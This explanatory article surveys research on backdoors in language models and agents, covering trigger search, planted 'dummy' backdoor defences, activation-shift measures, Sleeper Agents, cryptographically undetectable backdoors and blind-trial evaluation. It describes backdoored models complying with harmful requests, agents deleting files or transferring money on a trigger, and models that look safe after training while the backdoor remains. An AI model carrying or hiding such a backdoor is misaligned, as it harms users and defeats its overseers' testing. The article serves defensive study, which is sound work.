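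Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also lists triggers that aren't fixed phrases, such as dates, combinations of ordinary subject words, the name of a connected tool, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these occur only when the model runs inside a particular product, so a test in a chat window can't show that the model is safe to use elsewhere.

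Testing many ordinary prompts doesn't rule out an unknown trigger. If a model behaves well on 100,000 ordinary prompts, its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.003%, by the approximation given earlier (3 divided by the number of trials). But attackers can choose prompts that ordinary users never write.

### Planting a second backdoor

When defenders don't know a backdoor's trigger, some plant a backdoor of their own in the suspect model. They know the trigger for this second backdoor, so they can remove it and confirm that it is gone. They hope the unknown backdoor relies on the same parts of the network and disappears too.

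*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defense called Locphylax. In one example, the attacker's trigger is "Current year:2024". The defenders, who don't know the trigger, train the model to answer "What can I say" whenever a prompt contains "Make life better" or "Ahihihihihi". An extra term in the loss pulls the final-layer activations for these two triggers together. The activations for the attacker's trigger tend to move close to them, and that trigger often starts to produce the defenders' answer too. The defenders then retrain the model on prompts that contain their own triggers, paired with correct answers.

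The reported average ASR after Locphylax is 4.41%. Apart from rounding, that is the mean of the following nine results, for backdoors that had worked on 88% to 100% of inputs:

| Attacker's trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.64% | 7.50% | 8.25% |
| Phrase | 9.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Paragraph | 7.80% | 1.25% | 5.00% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left an average attack success rate of 41% on Mistral and about 90% on the other two models, so Locphylax was a large improvement. However, four of its nine results were above 5%, and a defender with one suspect model would not know which result to expect.

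Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, investigated why this approach might work. They planted pairs of backdoors in language models, all meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and measured the average change each trigger caused in every layer. They then compared the changes within each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. From the middle layers onward, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two nonsense words. For different types, such as a nonsense word and a literary style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may come from the answers, since both triggers lead the model to comply.

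Their defence plants the trigger "BadMagic" with 200 examples of compliance, then trains the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain the word. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B against three triggers that the defence did not use:

| Attacker's trigger | ASR before | ASR after training on refusals only | ASR after planting and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
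| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Grammatical construction | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

Each figure comes from 99 prompts, so 1.01% is one success and 7.07% is seven. The comparison with refusal training suggests that the planted trigger makes a difference. But the defenders had to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. When they planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove another that made the model comply with harmful requests.

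### When only the planted backdoor disappears

Defenders can remove a backdoor they planted themselves without removing the attacker's. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested this kind of defence on a retriever, a model that selects documents for an AI agent to read before it answers a question. The attacker's trigger made the retriever return an irrelevant document. The defenders planted a second backdoor with their own trigger, then removed it. In a check on 512 training examples, their trigger retrieved their chosen document every time before removal and never afterwards. Yet on one set of questions, answers with the attacker's trigger scored 28.07 out of 100 before the defence and 25.99 after it, compared with about 56 without the trigger.

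A defender who tested only the planted trigger would have reported complete success. This is weak evidence against planting in general, because the method was designed for image classifiers and the researchers leave a proper adaptation to retrievers for future work. But it does show that removing a known backdoor does not guarantee removing an unknown one in the same model. The researchers also found that limited planting and removal can make a backdoored retriever appear cleaner under detection methods, so a better detection score does not independently confirm that the backdoor is gone.

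### Activation-shift distance

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) examined when removing one backdoor also weakens others. They studied eight backdoors in six language models. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. They removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which its trigger had a normal continuation, then measured the attack success rate of the others.

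In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Training on the same text without any triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain why removing one backdoor suppressed another. The effect also occurred in a model that had acquired its French and German backdoors during its original training, where removing one removed the other.

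To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how much different removals change the model. They take prompts with, say, the French trigger and measure the average distance between each component's output before and after a removal. A component is an attention head or a feed-forward layer, and this average is its shift. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) compares the shifts from two removals:

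CASD = Σ |shift from the other removal − shift from the French removal|

where the sum runs over all components. Here is an invented example with only two:

| Backdoor removed | Shift of component 1 | Shift of component 2 | CASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| German | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "BOB" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Removing the German backdoor changes the model's handling of the French trigger by nearly the same amounts as removing the French backdoor does, so we would expect it to suppress the French backdoor too. Real models have many more components and much larger totals. As the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore another trigger, the French backdoor's ASR stayed high until the distance fell to a critical point, then dropped sharply. All the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended at a distance below about 300. Across all eight backdoors in that model,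 the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR averaged 0.93.

That correlation is partly built into the measure, which makes it weaker evidence. Both sets of shifts come from prompts with the French trigger. Any training that stops the model from switching to French will make it process those prompts more as it does after the French removal, because in both cases it continues in English. A small distance may therefore result from the suppression. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so it treats equally large changes in different directions as identical.

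A defender can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires knowing the attacker's trigger and having already removed that backdoor. The critical point also varies between models and backdoors, so 300 is not a general threshold. Bouger and colleagues caution that, because all the triggers had the same form, the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row.

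### Triggers that survive with a new effect

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used more varied triggers, including place names, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. Their backdoors made agents take harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money. They ran 115 experiments on one base model, Qwen3-8B, planting a defensive backdoor on top of the original and then removing the defensive one.

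Planting alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The original survived intact in 15 runs and partly in ten. In another 19, the original trigger still worked but now set off the defenders' planted action. A tester who looked only for the attacker's action could record an ASR of zero in those 19 runs, although the trigger still controlled the agent. (These 44 runs are 38% of the 115, which leaves about 6% unaccounted for, so the published tally seems incomplete.)

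Removing the defensive backdoor eliminated most of the surviving attacks. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed scores. This included 21 of the 22 runs where the training taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, and 14 of the 18 where it taught the agent to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action.

Models with several backdoors were harder to repair. When the researchers planted two to four original backdoors together, a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Removing one of the originals directly, using its real trigger, brought the attack success rate of the others in the same model below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. In the remaining eight, a defender who had found and removed one real backdoor would still have had a model with another working backdoor.

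### What separates success from failure

Removal seems more likely to carry over between similar triggers. In the agent experiments, planting a new backdoor left the original attack fully intact only when the two triggers were of different types. But similarity is not always enough, since removal failed to carry over between some of the three-word triggers, which all had the same form. A difference in procedure may explain these results. Huang and colleagues trained the new backdoor on top of the old one, which could overwrite the response to similar triggers, whereas Bouger and colleagues removed one of several backdoors already in the model.

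Removing one backdoor may also remove another that has a different trigger but the same aim. "BadMagic" and a Shakespearean style are very different triggers, but both led the model to comply with harmful requests, and removing one backdoor largely removed the other. The agent experiments, by contrast, showed no clear pattern when the results were grouped by the kind of task the harmful action belonged to. All of those actions were harmful tool calls, so they may have been too similar for the grouping to matter.

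With the three-word triggers, removal training had a greater effect on other backdoors when a larger share of the training text contained the trigger being removed. But with the retriever, longer removal training brought no consistent improvement.

The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, and often doesn't know the attacker's aim, so can't choose a backdoor that matches the attacker's. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different aims, though this may take more work and do some damage to the model. They did not test the defence against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could try to build a backdoor that changes the network in an unusual way, so that removing common backdoors does not remove it.

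### Sleeper Agents and sharper triggers

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) drew wide attention to the worry that safety training might miss the real trigger. Hubinger and colleagues backdoored language models and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe while the backdoor remained.

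Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees "Current Year: 2024" and sometimes when it sees similar phrases. Testers find some of the similar phrases and train the model to answer them normally. The model can learn to do this either by losing the backdoor or by responding only to the exact phrase. In both cases, it would pass tests on the similar phrases.

Later experiments show that training on a different trigger doesn't always have this effect. In the dummy-backdoor study, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor also complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", before the defenders had planted a backdoor with that word as its trigger. After they planted and removed that backdoor, the random string worked on only 1% of requests, so the model had not just learned to tell the two triggers apart. But the planting stage may have linked the triggers before the removal, which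 ordinary adversarial training would not do.

The agent experiments also show that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it. The backdoored agents produced a fixed phrase when they recognised a trigger, so the researchers could score recognition separately from the harmful action. In three models trained to announce the defensive trigger and decline, recognition stayed at 100% while the harmful action stopped. In one repaired model that the researchers examined internally, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers although the agent now behaved normally. Sharper recognition alone therefore doesn't prove that an attack works. However, none of these experiments repeats *Sleeper Agents*, so they don't overturn its warning about adversarial training without the real trigger.

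### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if some widely believed cryptographic assumptions hold.

One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor. But someone who can read the model's weights can easily find the part that checks signatures.

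Another construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) explains its limits. The proof for neural networks covers only those with a single hidden layer of random weights, which are very different from the trained networks people use. It assumes that finding a faint, sparse pattern in random numbers is computationally hard. The protection against detection is also slightly weaker than cryptographers usually require, because the tester's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero but not fast enough to count as negligible.

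Eggen and colleagues extended the idea to two modern image networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. None of the five defences they tested, including fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, stopped the attack without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable. They show that detecting it means telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, which they believe is infeasible in practice, and they assume the tester has no clean model for comparison. The failure of five defences doesn't establish that every other test would fail.

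They also argue that every trained network already contains directions an attacker could exploit, so an attacker only needs to find and amplify one to create a backdoor. If they are right, even a reference model that was never poisoned contains such directions, and no removal method could be expected to eliminate them.

These results rule out a general guarantee based on testing alone. They concern attackers who control training or edit the weights directly, so they don't show that backdoors from ordinary poisoned data are undetectable.

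### Removal without detection

A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The simplest way is to discard the model and train another on trusted data, but that gives up the savings from buying or downloading one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that take fewer resources than retraining. They compare removing an undetected backdoor to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

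Their approach builds on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of sums. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 7 + 30 and 5 − 30. The correct answers are 37 and 75, which the program adds to get 12. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer, without knowing which sums the program gets wrong.

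Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to models that predict a number. If the true relationship is close to linear, the defender can estimate the answer for a suspicious input without running the model on it. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, runs the model on those, and extends the line through their outputs to get an estimate. The defender repeats this and takes the median. This works because an attacker may have corrupted the model's output on one chosen input and everything near it, but can't corrupt the outputs on most random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

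This gives a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the model has been tampered with. The defender only needs to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. But the basic method can magnify errors by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, an error of 0.001 on ordinary inputs could become an error of 2.

The guarantee also requires that the true answers be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitably simple rule, and that the defender know how the inputs are distributed. No such rule is known for whether a photograph shows a frog or for what a chat model should say. The researchers regard their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work for real systems. Planting and removing a second backdoor already works on large language models in some tests, but it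 has no comparable guarantee.

### What an evaluator can claim without the trigger

An evaluator who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can report how often a removal method has worked on other backdoors and that it removed the one the defenders planted in this model. Neither result shows that the model has no backdoor. The evaluator also can't report a fall in the attacker's success rate, because nobody has measured that rate before or after the method was applied.

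Blind trials would support a broader claim. One team inserts backdoors in some copies of the same base model and leaves other copies clean. Another team applies the removal method without knowing the triggers, the attacker's aims or the number of backdoors. In many of the trials, the backdoors that the second team plants as part of the method should differ from the original ones in both trigger type and aim, since the method seems most likely to fail in those cases. A control group should receive the same amount of training without a planted backdoor. The first team then tests the original triggers and looks for any abnormal response, because a trigger may now have a different effect.

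If a removal method works on all of 59 backdoors drawn at random from a defined collection, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the method would fail on fewer than 5% of that collection. Attackers don't choose backdoors at random, so a separate group that knows the method should also try to defeat it. The evaluator should report results for each combination of trigger and aim, because a method with a high overall success rate could still fail every time on one kind of backdoor.

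For models that act through tools, an evaluator can also test the surrounding system. Matsuoka notes that a model running locally without network access can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain. If separate software blocks payments and file deletions that a person has not approved, the evaluator can assume the model is compromised and test those controls by submitting harmful actions directly. The result is evidence of how much damage an unknown trigger could do, even if nobody knows whether one exists.
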